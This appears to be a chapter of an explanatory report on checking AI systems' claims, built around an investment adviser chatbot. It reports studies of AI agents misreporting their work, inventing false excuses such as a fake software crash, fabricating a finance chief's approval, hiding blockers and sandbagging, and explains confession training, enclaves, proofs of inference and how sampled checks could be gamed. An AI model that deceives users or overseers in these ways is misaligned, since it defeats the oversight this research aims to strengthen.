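They suspect that training is the cause. If a grader sees only the final report, falsely claiming to have read 200 files scores as well as reading them and takes far less work. Admitting that 50 remain unread may score lower. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its older model o3, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

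### False reasons for a refusal

A report can also be false when the system has kept its constraint. Suppose the adviser correctly refuses to transfer Ana's money because it hasn't confirmed her identity, but tells her that the payment system is down. C2 holds, so the monitor flags nothing. Ana waits for a repair, though she only needed to send her passport.

Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, studied this kind of excuse at the bank J.P. Morgan. In an early trial of a banking agent built on GPT-4o, a user threatened that the connection would "die" unless the agent gave out information. The agent replied three times with what looked like a software crash, including memory addresses. No such error had occurred, and the agent carried on normally once the user moved on to the security code.

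In the experiments that followed, GPT-4o had to help a customer with billing while its rules blocked access to the billing data. A second model played the customer, who became increasingly frustrated. The researchers then removed the agent's honest ways to respond one by one, for example by forbidding it to step out of its role as a bank employee. At the four lowest levels of pressure, it invented no excuses in 360 turns. At two of the higher levels, it invented excuses in six of eight 60-turn sessions, between 1 and 30 times in each of the six. In one case it blamed a slow hand-off between the customer records system and a billing module, but its instructions mentioned no billing module or hand-off.

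This is thin evidence about how often customers hear such excuses. Rodríguez and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, an old model, and the fake crash happened only once. Their instructions at the higher levels also permitted "plausible explanations" and hinted at cover stories, so the idea did not come entirely from the agent.

At the lower of those two levels, agents in four of the bank's five divisions invented excuses, but the compliance agent did not. Its formal role let it say, truthfully, that it was not authorised to comment. Anyone who writes an agent's rules could give it a similar truthful answer. For example, the firm could allow its adviser to tell Ana, "I can't move money until I've confirmed who you are."

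### Training a model to confess

If models write misleading reports because a good-looking report earns a reward, a developer could ask for a second report that earns its reward differently. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a test of this idea on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the user, and training rewards the answer in the usual way, for correctness, style, safety and so on.
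2. A system message then asks the model for a confession about that answer.
3. The confession lists every explicit or implicit instruction that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements.
4. A separate grader scores the confession for honesty alone. This score never changes the reward for the answer.

A model that cheated on the task can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model can't count the words reliably, so it writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to convince the grader. In its confession, it marks the length instruction as not followed.

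Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect a model that cheats on a task not to cheat on its confession too. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so faking has the higher expected reward. A false confession might also fool its grader half the time, but an honest one only has to point to the fake, and the grader is much more than 50% likely to confirm it. Confessing honestly therefore has a higher expected reward than lying.

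The argument is convincing for admissions of violations but much weaker for reports of compliance. To confirm that a model complied, a grader has to check the whole answer for violations, which is the hard problem that confessions were meant to avoid.

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke scheming, cheating, broken instructions and made-up facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it 4.4% of the time. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers, so the share of violations the model failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in half of its answers, and 22% if it broke them in a fifth.

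Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to list the misbehaviour as a failed instruction instead of saying that it was unsure. Most tests showed this improvement, but confessions appeared to get worse in a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. In that test, the model learns that its developers will not release it if it scores above 50%. It often confessed to giving wrong answers without saying that it was trying to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues describe most of these cases as borderline, but a safety team would most want to know the reason that the model left out.

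### Violations the model does not recognise

Almost all the missed confessions that OpenAI examined happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise that it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about the model's motives, but it also limits what a confession can reveal.

When Ben used his own passport to access Ana's money, the adviser saw a successful identity check on Ana's account, so even an honest confession would list C2 as followed. The trace contains the same mistake, so comparing the two would only make the firm more confident in a false statement.

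A confession also covers only the instructions the model lists in it. If the list leaves out an unwritten rule, such as not pressing a client who has just lost money, the confession will not mention breaking it. Barak and colleagues accept that a fixed format may miss problems nobody thought to ask about, and that the model's written reasoning can sometimes reveal them. When they gave a monitor confessions in place of that reasoning, the monitor often did worse, though confessions helped on some tests.

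Lee and colleagues checked a set of document violations to see whether the agent had recognised the rule. In 89% of them, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Failure to recognise a rule therefore can't explain most of the violations they found. These agents had the information they needed to report truthfully, so confession training could help most in cases like these.

### Whether the training made the model more honest

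Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic has studied similar training, doubts that OpenAI's results show an improvement in honesty. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without the extra training, and the training tasks gave it no obvious reason to lie in a confession. Marks thinks the model probably learned to write more thorough confessions. Researchers at OpenAI then looked at the confessions the model had missed before the extra training and found no deliberate omissions there either. They agree that thoroughness may explain the gain but don't rule out that honesty improved too.

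Marks's own group trained models to report truthfully on themselves, which raised their average honesty from 27% to 52% in five unfamiliar settings. In three of those settings, the researchers had deliberately taught the models to lie. Marks concludes that such training works only if it includes situations where the model would otherwise have lied. His group also tried to create a separate channel for honest answers, which is the central idea of confessions, but this did no better than making the model more honest in general. He still expects that the idea can work.

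OpenAI's best reply is an experiment with the word-count task, in which the model did have something to hide. The company deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the grader in its answers, yet its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure. But OpenAI did not train a second model on the same task without rewarding confessions. Its researchers expect that such a model would have confessed much less, while Marks doesn't think its confessions would have become less honest. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show how much of the honesty came from rewarding confessions.

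A more thorough report is useful to the firm either way. The dispute matters more for models that have a reason to conceal what they did, because thoroughness alone would not make them admit it.

### Obstacles left out of the report

New models can report less honestly than earlier ones. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's system card calls this "blocker deception". The company added instructions to Codex, its programming agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

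Instructions were less effective in an earlier study, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which gave 11 older models 200 tasks with obstacles such as a broken file reader or a document that did not exist. In tasks where the agent couldn't open the file it needed, GPT-4.1 failed to report the problem 27.5% of the time and Kimi-K2 97.5% of the time. Some agents wrote a file themselves and presented it as the one they had failed to download. Telling the models not to do such things helped only a little. The newer models may follow instructions better.

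The instructions in Codex can protect only people who use Codex. A firm that builds its adviser on the same model has to write and test its own instructions. It also has to choose an output format that lets the adviser report a failure. Guo and colleagues found that agents concealed more failures when the task required a strict output format. A form that accepts only "transferred" or "declined", for example, leaves no way to report "I couldn't open the client's file".

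### Using a report to decide what to check

A lay reader would see nothing wrong in 111 of the 178 reports (62%) that Lee and colleagues' models gave after breaking a rule. Suppose the adviser breaks a rule in 10% of sessions and its reports hide violations at the same rate. If it never reports a violation that did not happen, a clean report lowers the chance of a violation from 10% to about 6.5%, which is far too little to justify skipping other checks.

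A system's admission that it broke a rule is much more useful than its claim that it complied. The firm then knows which session to check and which rule to look for, and confirming a stated violation takes less work than searching for an unknown one. The firm can hold the transfer while someone checks, so a false admission delays Ana only briefly.

The firm can make clean reports easier to check by requiring details that an auditor can compare with other records, such as "identity check 4471 succeeded at 10:02, and the transfer followed at 10:04." "I followed all the rules" gives the auditor nothing to look up. Smyth and colleagues found the false claims in their study by comparing the agent's final report with its tool calls.

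The agent must not be able to write those records itself. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs, Muse Glimmer 30B had to file a regulatory return that still needed the finance chief's signature. It added a note to the return saying that he had approved it by email, submitted the return, and then reported the approval as fact. An auditor comparing the report with the note would have found that they agreed. But the finance chief's mailbox would have shown that no approval existed, just as the passport that the identity service scanned would have shown Ben's name.

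For the rule against talking cautious clients into risky funds, the only record of compliance may be the conversation itself, and staff can't read a million conversations a day. They can start with the ones where the chatbot reported pushing too hard. They also need to read a random sample of those where it reported no violation, because that is the only way to find out how many violations it didn't report.

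## Cryptographic and hardware evidence of which system ran

Suppose the firm proved C1, built the monitor for C2 and ran its 3,000 test conversations on a model it calls version 7. In July, Ana gets advice from a system that the app also calls version 7. She can't check whether it is the same system. The firm could be using a smaller model to save money, or an attacker could be changing the text before it reaches her. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes this problem and warns that even good output is an unreliable guide to which model wrote it. Auditors also need to be able to check which system ran, as the announcement of the *AViD Workshop 2026* points out.

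### Fixing the weights and the log

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The standard function SHA-256 produces 64 characters, and nobody knows how to find two files that give the same string. The firm commits to its weights by publishing their hash in March. It can't later pass off different weights as the March ones, and competitors can't work out the weights from the hash. Anyone who gets hold of the weights can hash them and compare the result with the published hash.

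With a Merkle tree, the firm can also reveal one piece of the data and show that it belongs to the whole. The firm hashes every piece, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left, which it publishes. To reveal a piece, it sends the piece with one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. For a billion pieces, it sends about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

A hash chain does a similar job for logs. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If somebody at the firm inserts a missing identity check a week after the transfer, every later hash changes. The firm could recompute them all, so the chain is useful only if an outsider holds a recent hash. If the firm sends its latest hash to a regulator every hour, it has at most an hour to rewrite an entry unnoticed. A public log, or transparency log, also makes it harder for the firm to show one history to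 the auditor and another to Ana.

None of this would have exposed the false confirmation that let Ben into Ana's account, because that entry was wrong from the start. A commitment to the weights is not enough either, because the firm can publish the hash of the audited model and then use a different model to answer clients. Each reply has to be connected to the hash, either by protected hardware or by a mathematical proof about the computation.

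### An audit inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that runs a program in encrypted memory, so that even the computer's owner can't see or change what happens inside. The chip holds a signing key that the owner can't extract. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hash. The signed hash is called an attestation. A person elsewhere can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key, then compare the hash with that of the published software.

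Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around this, for cases where the developer won't share its weights and the auditor won't share its tests. Applied to the adviser, it would work like this:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and the test conversations.
2. An enclave starts from public software and creates a fresh encryption key. The chip signs a statement covering both the software and the key. The firm and the auditor each check it.
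3. The firm encrypts its weights with that key and uploads them. The auditor does the same with the tests. Neither can read the other's files.
4. The enclave hashes everything it received, runs the tests and produces one overall result, such as "0 violations in 3,000 conversations". The chip signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model and the tests, and the enclave publishes it in a transparency log.
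5. The live service runs in another enclave, which fetches the signed result from the log. When the firm loads a model, the enclave compares its hash with the one in the result and stops if they differ.
6. Ana's app checks the live enclave's attestation and sends her question encrypted. The reply comes back with a signed statement that covers the model's hash, her question, the answer and the audit result. The app checks the signature and looks up the result in the log.

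Ana can keep that last statement as a receipt. If the advice turns out to break C1, she can show a regulator that an audited model gave it.

The hashes have to cover more than the weights. In June a colleague added a line to the adviser's instructions, which left the weights unchanged, so the app would detect the change only if the chip also measured the instructions. The firm could have the chip measure the monitor for C2 as well, which would answer the objection in its assurance case that the proof about the monitor covers an older version. However, every small repair changes the hash, and the firm then has to repeat the audit.

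### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The enclave had no graphics processor (GPU) and little memory, so they compressed the weights to 4 bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered exam questions, summaries and toxic requests:

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, 4 cores | GPU |
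|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Exam questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU, mostly because the enclave had no GPU. The protection roughly doubled the cost. The paper's headline overhead of 21.7 times compares the unprotected processor with the GPU. At the enclave's 1.84 tokens per second, a 300-token reply would take nearly three minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about five times with GPUs that support enclaves, but they did not build that version.

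The protocol lets an enclave compress a model and sign a statement that the small version came from the large one, so that the firm can audit the small version and serve the large one. The signature is good evidence of where the small model came from, but not that the two behave alike. In this test, one answered 51.4% of the exam questions correctly and the other 58.9%. For C1, the firm should audit the version its clients use.

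### When every signature is valid

If Ana's app finds that everything matches, she has good evidence that the audited model wrote her reply. But if the 3,000 test conversations included nobody who had just lost money, signing the result doesn't make it evidence of how the model treats such clients. The tests are secret, which stops the firm from training the model to pass them, so Ana has to trust the auditor to have asked the right questions. The chip would also have signed the result if the audit had found 300 violations, so the signature alone doesn't show that the model kept its constraints.

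Ben's transfer would pass as well. The enclave would run the correct monitor on the entry "Ana's identity: confirmed" and sign a true statement that it had done so. The receipt would go to Ben, because he is the one in the chat.

If the firm also supplies the app that checks the signatures, it can make the app show a green tick even when the signatures are invalid. Ana needs a checking program from somebody else, or somebody else to run one for her.

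### Trusting the chip

The arrangement depends on the company that makes the hardware. In the prototype, Amazon both made the enclave and ran the data centre. Anyone who stole the signing key or found a way into the enclave could produce valid attestations for an unaudited model. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on different makes of enclave. Attestations include the version of the enclave's base software, so a checker can reject versions with known vulnerabilities, but this doesn't protect against vulnerabilities that nobody has reported.

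The firm could run the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers and let each client choose which manufacturer to trust. A forged result would then be less likely to fool every client, but leaks would be more likely, since breaking any one enclave is enough to expose the weights and the tests.

Somebody also has to decide which software to trust. In Anthropic's design for confidential inference, that decision is made at the server that hands out decryption keys. Ana gains little from an attestation that a program ran if only the firm has read the program. Anthropic is exploring versions in which other parties check the code and run their own key servers.

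*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how outsiders can do this checking. They build the public source code themselves, compare its hash with the one in the certificate, and use public logs to see what ran on a given day. Miller also reports that a researcher recently planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including one that serves models only from protected hardware. The disconnection doesn't show whether anything leaked from inside an enclave or from the systems around it, and a valid attestation describes only the software in the enclave.

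Whether attestation is enough also depends on how strong the opponent is. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use. Commercial technology already supports fifteen of them, but he judged none adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. An investment firm is a much weaker opponent, so attestation may well be enough for C1 and C2.

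### Proving the computation

With a cryptographic proof, the checker does not have to trust the chip maker. The firm publishes a commitment to its weights, runs the model, and writes the run as a large set of equations between whole numbers. It commits to all the intermediate values and then proves that they satisfy the equations. The checker needs the published commitment and the proof, but not the weights.

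Most of a neural network's computation consists of long sums, and the method for checking them is called sumcheck. Suppose, for example, that the firm has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 4 and 6 and claims that they add up to 18. It writes them as the values of the formula 3 + x + 2y, where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The firm sends the line 8 + 2x. At x = 0 this gives the sum of the first two numbers, and at x = 1 the sum of the last two. The checker confirms that 8 + 10 = 18, then picks a random value for x, say 7. The line gives 22 there.
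2. The firm has to justify the 22. It sends 10 + 2y, which is the formula with x fixed at 7. The checker confirms that 10 + 12 = 22, then picks y = 3, where the line gives 16.
3. The checker asks the firm to open its commitment at x = 7 and y = 3. The formula gives 3 + 7 + 6 = 16, so the claim passes.

If the firm had claimed 19, it would have had to send a false line in the first round. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so a random x would almost certainly expose the false line or force the firm to lie again in the next round. The check takes two rounds for four numbers and only about 30 for a billion. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for large language models, draws the checker's random values from a set of about 2^124, so a firm has almost no chance of passing a false claim by luck. In practice, the firm calculates these values by hashing everything it has sent so far,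 which lets anyone check the finished proof later without talking to the firm.

For steps in a network that are not sums, the firm commits to a table of correct inputs and outputs and proves that every pair it used is in the table. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that generating the proof takes much longer than running the model because AI chips are fast at low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on larger numbers. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. Solberg counts about 600 billion committed values for running 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters.

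A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the claim is true. Several of the new systems do not have this property. Each Sable proof exposes a few of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that all of them could be reconstructed from about 19,000 proofs. This doesn't matter if the model's weights are already public, but a firm with a secret model and a million conversations a day could expose all its weights in less than a day if it issued a proof for each conversation.

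### Why ordinary inference is hard to prove

Language models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, so the order of additions can affect the result, as it did for the toy adviser. On a busy server, that order can depend on how many other requests the machine is processing. This usually makes no visible difference, but if two possible next words are almost tied, a tiny change can swap them, and every later word may then differ. So the same weights and question don't always give the same answer, and there is no single correct computation to prove.

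Most provers avoid the problem by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixed rounding rules. This creates another problem, because the equations hold only up to multiples of a prime number. If the prime were 7, then 12 and 5 would count as equal, and a firm could write 5 where the true value was 12. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and some sums inside a large model can reach half of that. Solberg therefore proves limits on every quantity so that none can wrap around.

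The whole-number model differs slightly from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next token as the ordinary version at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection. Its versions of two Qwen3 models score within two percentage points of the originals on general-knowledge and mathematics benchmarks. An adviser with nearly the same benchmark scores could still treat some cautious clients differently, so an audit of the floating-point model doesn't carry over to the version that the proof describes.

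*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove ordinary floating-point serving directly. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and it remains open whether that version of the method is zero-knowledge.

### Five systems from 2026

The new systems differ in how much of the computation they prove.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of a model separately and links the proofs with hashes. The hash of one layer's output must match the hash of the next layer's input, so a firm can't substitute different numbers between layers. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) commits to the values between all parts of the model, then proves only a random selection of the parts.

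In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) replace full proofs with random checks. The firm commits to the value of every neuron. The checker starts at a random output neuron, recalculates its value from the neurons that feed it, moves to one of those at random, and repeats until it reaches the input. The researchers first considered checking isolated neurons, but many of those checks passed wrong models, which often differed from the right one only in late layers.

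Anthropic's FlashProve is the largest of these systems. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports FlashProve's measurements on Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token.

| System | Model | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's FlashProve | 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 17 seconds | 18.8 MB | By default, one token from a whole-number model |
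| Solberg's Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | 135 MiB | A whole reply from a whole-number model |
| Lim and Yong's sampled proofs | 70 billion | 1,259 seconds | 46 seconds | 4.3 MiB | 5 of the model's 163 parts |
| Wang's NanoZK | One small block, 128 numbers wide | 94 seconds | About 2 seconds | About 6 KB | Every step in the block |
| Anchuri and colleagues' path checks | 7 billion | Milliseconds | Recalculates one neuron per layer on each path | Somewhat larger than full proofs | Values on random paths fit the weights |

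These times come from different machines and cover different amounts of work, so the table is not a ranking. NanoZK's figure for GPT-2, about 14 minutes for all 12 layers, is a projection. Lim and Yong's measurements use test settings that might let whoever generated them forge proofs, so a real service would need a secure setup first.

The last column matters most to Ana. Solberg reports that FlashProve's default proof covers only the model's single most likely next token. An optional check covers every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard, and it also accepts a reply that has been cut short. If the model wrote "This fund has done well, but it is too risky for you", the firm could cut everything after "well" and still have a valid proof. Sable's proof includes the rule for where a reply must stop.

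Chatbots usually choose words partly at random, so even with the right model, the firm could generate 100 replies and send the one that recommends its own fund. Sable prevents this by deriving the random choices from a number the client supplies, which leaves the firm one permitted reply. The firm could still refuse to answer until a client's number produced a reply it liked, so clients would have to count refusals.

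The method from Anchuri and colleagues takes the least computation but gives the weakest evidence. They argue that it is secure because two models with very different outputs must also differ internally. In their experiments, the checks never missed such a model, and a few deliberate attempts to fake the internal values failed. But if a firm retrained its adviser slightly, so that it favoured one fund and otherwise behaved as before, the internal differences might be too small to detect by checking a random path.

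### Checking 8 layers out of 80

Suppose the adviser has 80 layers and the firm replaces one of them with a calculation that takes less compute. For each response, the firm commits to the values passed between all the layers. The checker then draws 8 layers at random, and the firm has to prove that it computed those correctly. The chance that the altered layer is among them is 8/80, or 10%.

If the firm does this in 50 responses and the checker makes a new draw for each, the checker has about a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9^50) of catching the firm at least once. But for each client who receives an altered response, there is a 90% chance that nobody notices. If the firm alters only one response in a thousand, the checker needs roughly 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of catching it.

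The general formula, which Lim and Yong use, gives the chance of missing b altered layers out of M when the checker draws s of them:

C(M − b, s) / C(M, s)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With two altered layers, the chance of catching at least one rises from 10% to about 19%. In Lim and Yong's run with 70 billion parameters, the program always proved the parts that handle the question and the answer, plus 3 of the other 161 parts, chosen at random. If one of those 161 had been altered, a single check would have had a 1.9% chance of catching it, and 160 independent checks would be needed to raise that chance to 95%.

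Sampling saves less work than these fractions suggest. On a smaller model, proving 7 of 47 parts (about 15%) took 22% of the time needed to prove them all. Lim and Yong also reduced the work by putting twelve requests into one proof, but the twelve share a single draw, so they count as one check.

All of this assumes the firm commits before it can know the draw. If it knew the 8 layers in advance, it could calculate those honestly and cheat in the other 72. Deriving the draw from a hash of the firm's own commitment is not enough, because the firm can make a commitment in private, see which layers come up, and try again with slightly different false values if the draw includes an altered layer. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2. With one altered layer in 80, nine attempts in ten succeed, so at that speed the firm could find passing commitments for all 50 altered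 responses in less than a second.

Their remedy is for an outside service to record one commitment per request before anyone knows the random number, which then comes from the auditor or a public source. The auditor also has to treat a missing proof as a failure, because otherwise the firm could stay silent whenever the number was unfavorable.

### From infeasible to expensive

In March 2026, Anchuri and colleagues wrote that full proofs for machine-learning models "still appear to be infeasible". Xia and colleagues report that zkLLM, the system many papers used as a benchmark, took 803 seconds to prove a run of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. In September, Lim and Yong still estimated that proving a large transformer takes orders of magnitude more work than running it, and their run at 70 billion parameters proved 5 of 163 parts.

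The claim that cryptographic proofs are out of reach for large models is outdated. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one GPU, for a model that uses slightly more parameters per token than the one zkLLM was tested on. That is more than 40 times zkLLM's rate, though zkLLM ran on an older GPU. If each of the firm's million daily conversations fitted into 1,024 tokens, a little over 100 GPUs could prove them all.

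The September judgement about cost still holds. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and 94 times under the heaviest load tested. Solberg puts Sable's proving time at 41 to 50 times the time needed to run the same whole-number model, and the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. Proving a million such requests a day would cost $64,000 a day, while proving a random 1% of them would cost $640. If 300 replies had been altered, the 1% sample would have a 95% chance of catching at least one, provided the firm had committed to every reply before the draw.

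The 1,024-token window is a tighter limit for an adviser, because it holds roughly 750 words and a client who talks for an hour will go well past that. FlashProve's commitment to the weights also covers only about 16 million requests, so at a million requests a day the firm would have to spend 39 minutes making a new one every 16 days. FlashProve seems to be "near-term" on Ansari's scale, which means the technology exists but needs two or three years of integration or scaling up.

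The software that checks these proofs needs checking as well. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that its protocol rejects false claims and hides the weights. They also wrote a slow checker in Lean that accepts only what the theorem covers, and a fast one in C++ that agreed with it on every test. Pogorelec notes that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, so a person still has to compare them. The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified, so a bug there could leak the weights, though it shouldn't let a false claim past a correct checker.

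Ana could run the check on a good laptop. She would download 6.5 MB once and nearly 19 MB for each reply, then wait about 20 seconds. Few clients will do that for every message. A consumer group or a regulator could check a random sample of replies for them, using its own copy of the checker and a list of the hashes that passed an audit.

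## Outside audits and the disclosures that reach the public

A list of hashes that passed an audit protects Ana only if the audit was good. She can't easily judge that, because the auditor worked from records she will never see. She usually gets a short conclusion, and she may never learn whether there was an audit.

### What an auditor can examine

If the firm hires an auditor to check C2, the auditor can read the formula, confirm that the proof covers the monitor in use, and ask staff whether they can move money some other way. The auditor can also compare records that the other checks never compare. For example, checking the names on a sample of passport scans against the names on the accounts would probably reveal the bug that let Ben into Ana's account, if it had affected enough clients.

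If the chatbot runs on a rented model, the firm's auditor can't see how the developer trained it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. Auditors would check each company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with relevant standards. They would have access to the model's internals, the training process, the company's records of its decisions, and its staff. An audit run in protected hardware can keep the weights secret from the auditor and the tests secret from the developer, but it can't include interviews with staff.

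That wider access would let auditors see choices that are hard to detect by testing a finished model. For example, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, an auditor who could read its training records might have asked why the company had left out the exercises about respecting limits.

The proposal does not cover companies that, like the firm, only build on somebody else's model. But Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model. Ana therefore depends on an audit of the developer to check the model's training and a separate audit of the firm to check its monitor for C2.

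Most of what the auditors read will stay confidential. The developer doesn't want competitors to learn how it trains its models, and a detailed account of its safeguards could help attackers get around them. Developers already withhold details of how they think people might misuse their models to make biological or chemical weapons. Test questions also lose their value once a developer can train on them, and the firm can't publish its clients' conversations without their consent.

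Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to let auditors see such material without releasing it. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarise documents that are too sensitive to share. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version.

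### Four levels of assurance

If the firm tells Ana that it passed an independent audit, the auditor may have spent months inside the company or may only have read test results that the firm supplied. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish between such audits:

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor can conclude | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
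| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information the company supplies | Mainly something about the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across systems and company processes | More confidence than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
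| AAL-4 | The fewest assumptions taken on trust | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

At AAL-1, the auditor may have to accept the company's word on which model it supplied for testing. Commitments and attestation could remove that assumption, but they wouldn't help the auditor discover that staff had left an embarrassing test out of the file. To rule out deception, the auditor has to know what the complete file should contain.

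Many current assessments probably fall short of AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessors work from public information and publicly available products. Some developers give assessors more access, usually under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. A favourable quotation in a system card may therefore come from a narrow assessment, and readers often can't tell how narrow it was.

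Even with limited access, outsiders can find safety problems that a developer has missed. Before some releases, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found problems that the developers then fixed. These cases don't show how many problems the outsiders missed.

An audit can also go out of date. Brundage et al. warn that a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change their models and the software around them. They want each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when any of them stops holding. Under that rule, the line a colleague added to the adviser's instructions in June would have cancelled the March result for C1, and the firm could no longer have shown it to clients.

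The levels are a proposal, and some of Brundage's co-authors work for Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, or UL Solutions, which certifies products. They know current practice well, but their employers would gain from a larger market for audits.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The firm normally chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who reports too many problems may lose the next contract to a more lenient one. Suppose a bad system has a 30% chance of passing any one audit, and the firm hires three auditors who work independently. The chance that at least one of them passes it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the firm then publishes only a passing result, Ana sees a clean audit and doesn't learn about the other two.

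Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms make it harder to shop around for a favourable result, and that people moving between an AI company and an audit firm wait before starting. A non-profit body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as a US board oversees the accountants who audit public companies. Disclosure alone would leave auditors dependent on their clients' money, so Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to pay them.

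The concern has some support from research on air pollution. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) cites findings of false data from both regulated companies and the outside auditors who checked them. The paper itself is about New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or in the result. But the employer still hires the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to keep the employer satisfied.

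### What each audience gets under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to give different information to different people. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products or parts of products, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Others are on a list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring and school admissions. These are the main duties to provide information about the listed uses:

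| Audience | What they get | Article | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities | Technical documentation that shows how the system meets the Act's requirements | 11 | 2 December 2027 |
| Deployers | Instructions for use, including the system's accuracy and limitations | 13 | 2 December 2027 |
| Workers, and people subject to decisions | Notice that a high-risk system is in use | 26 | 2 December 2027 |
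| An affected person who asks | An explanation of the decision | 86 | 2 August 2026, but perhaps with little effect yet |

Investment advice is not on the list, so Ana would get none of this from the adviser. The list also excludes biometric systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, so these duties would not normally cover a face check used for C2 either. The Act does require the firm to make sure Ana knows she is talking to an AI system.

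She would be entitled to more information if she applied for a job and the employer's system ranked her too low for an interview. Article 26 would require the employer to tell her that it was using such a system. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, would let her ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

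The employer might answer that the system ranked applicants by relevant experience and that a recruiter interviewed the top twenty. That explanation could be true and useful, but Ana still couldn't tell whether the system ranks women lower than equally qualified men. To find out, she would need results for many applicants. If the system's developer had tested for this, the test results would belong in the technical documentation, which none of the four articles gives her a right to see.

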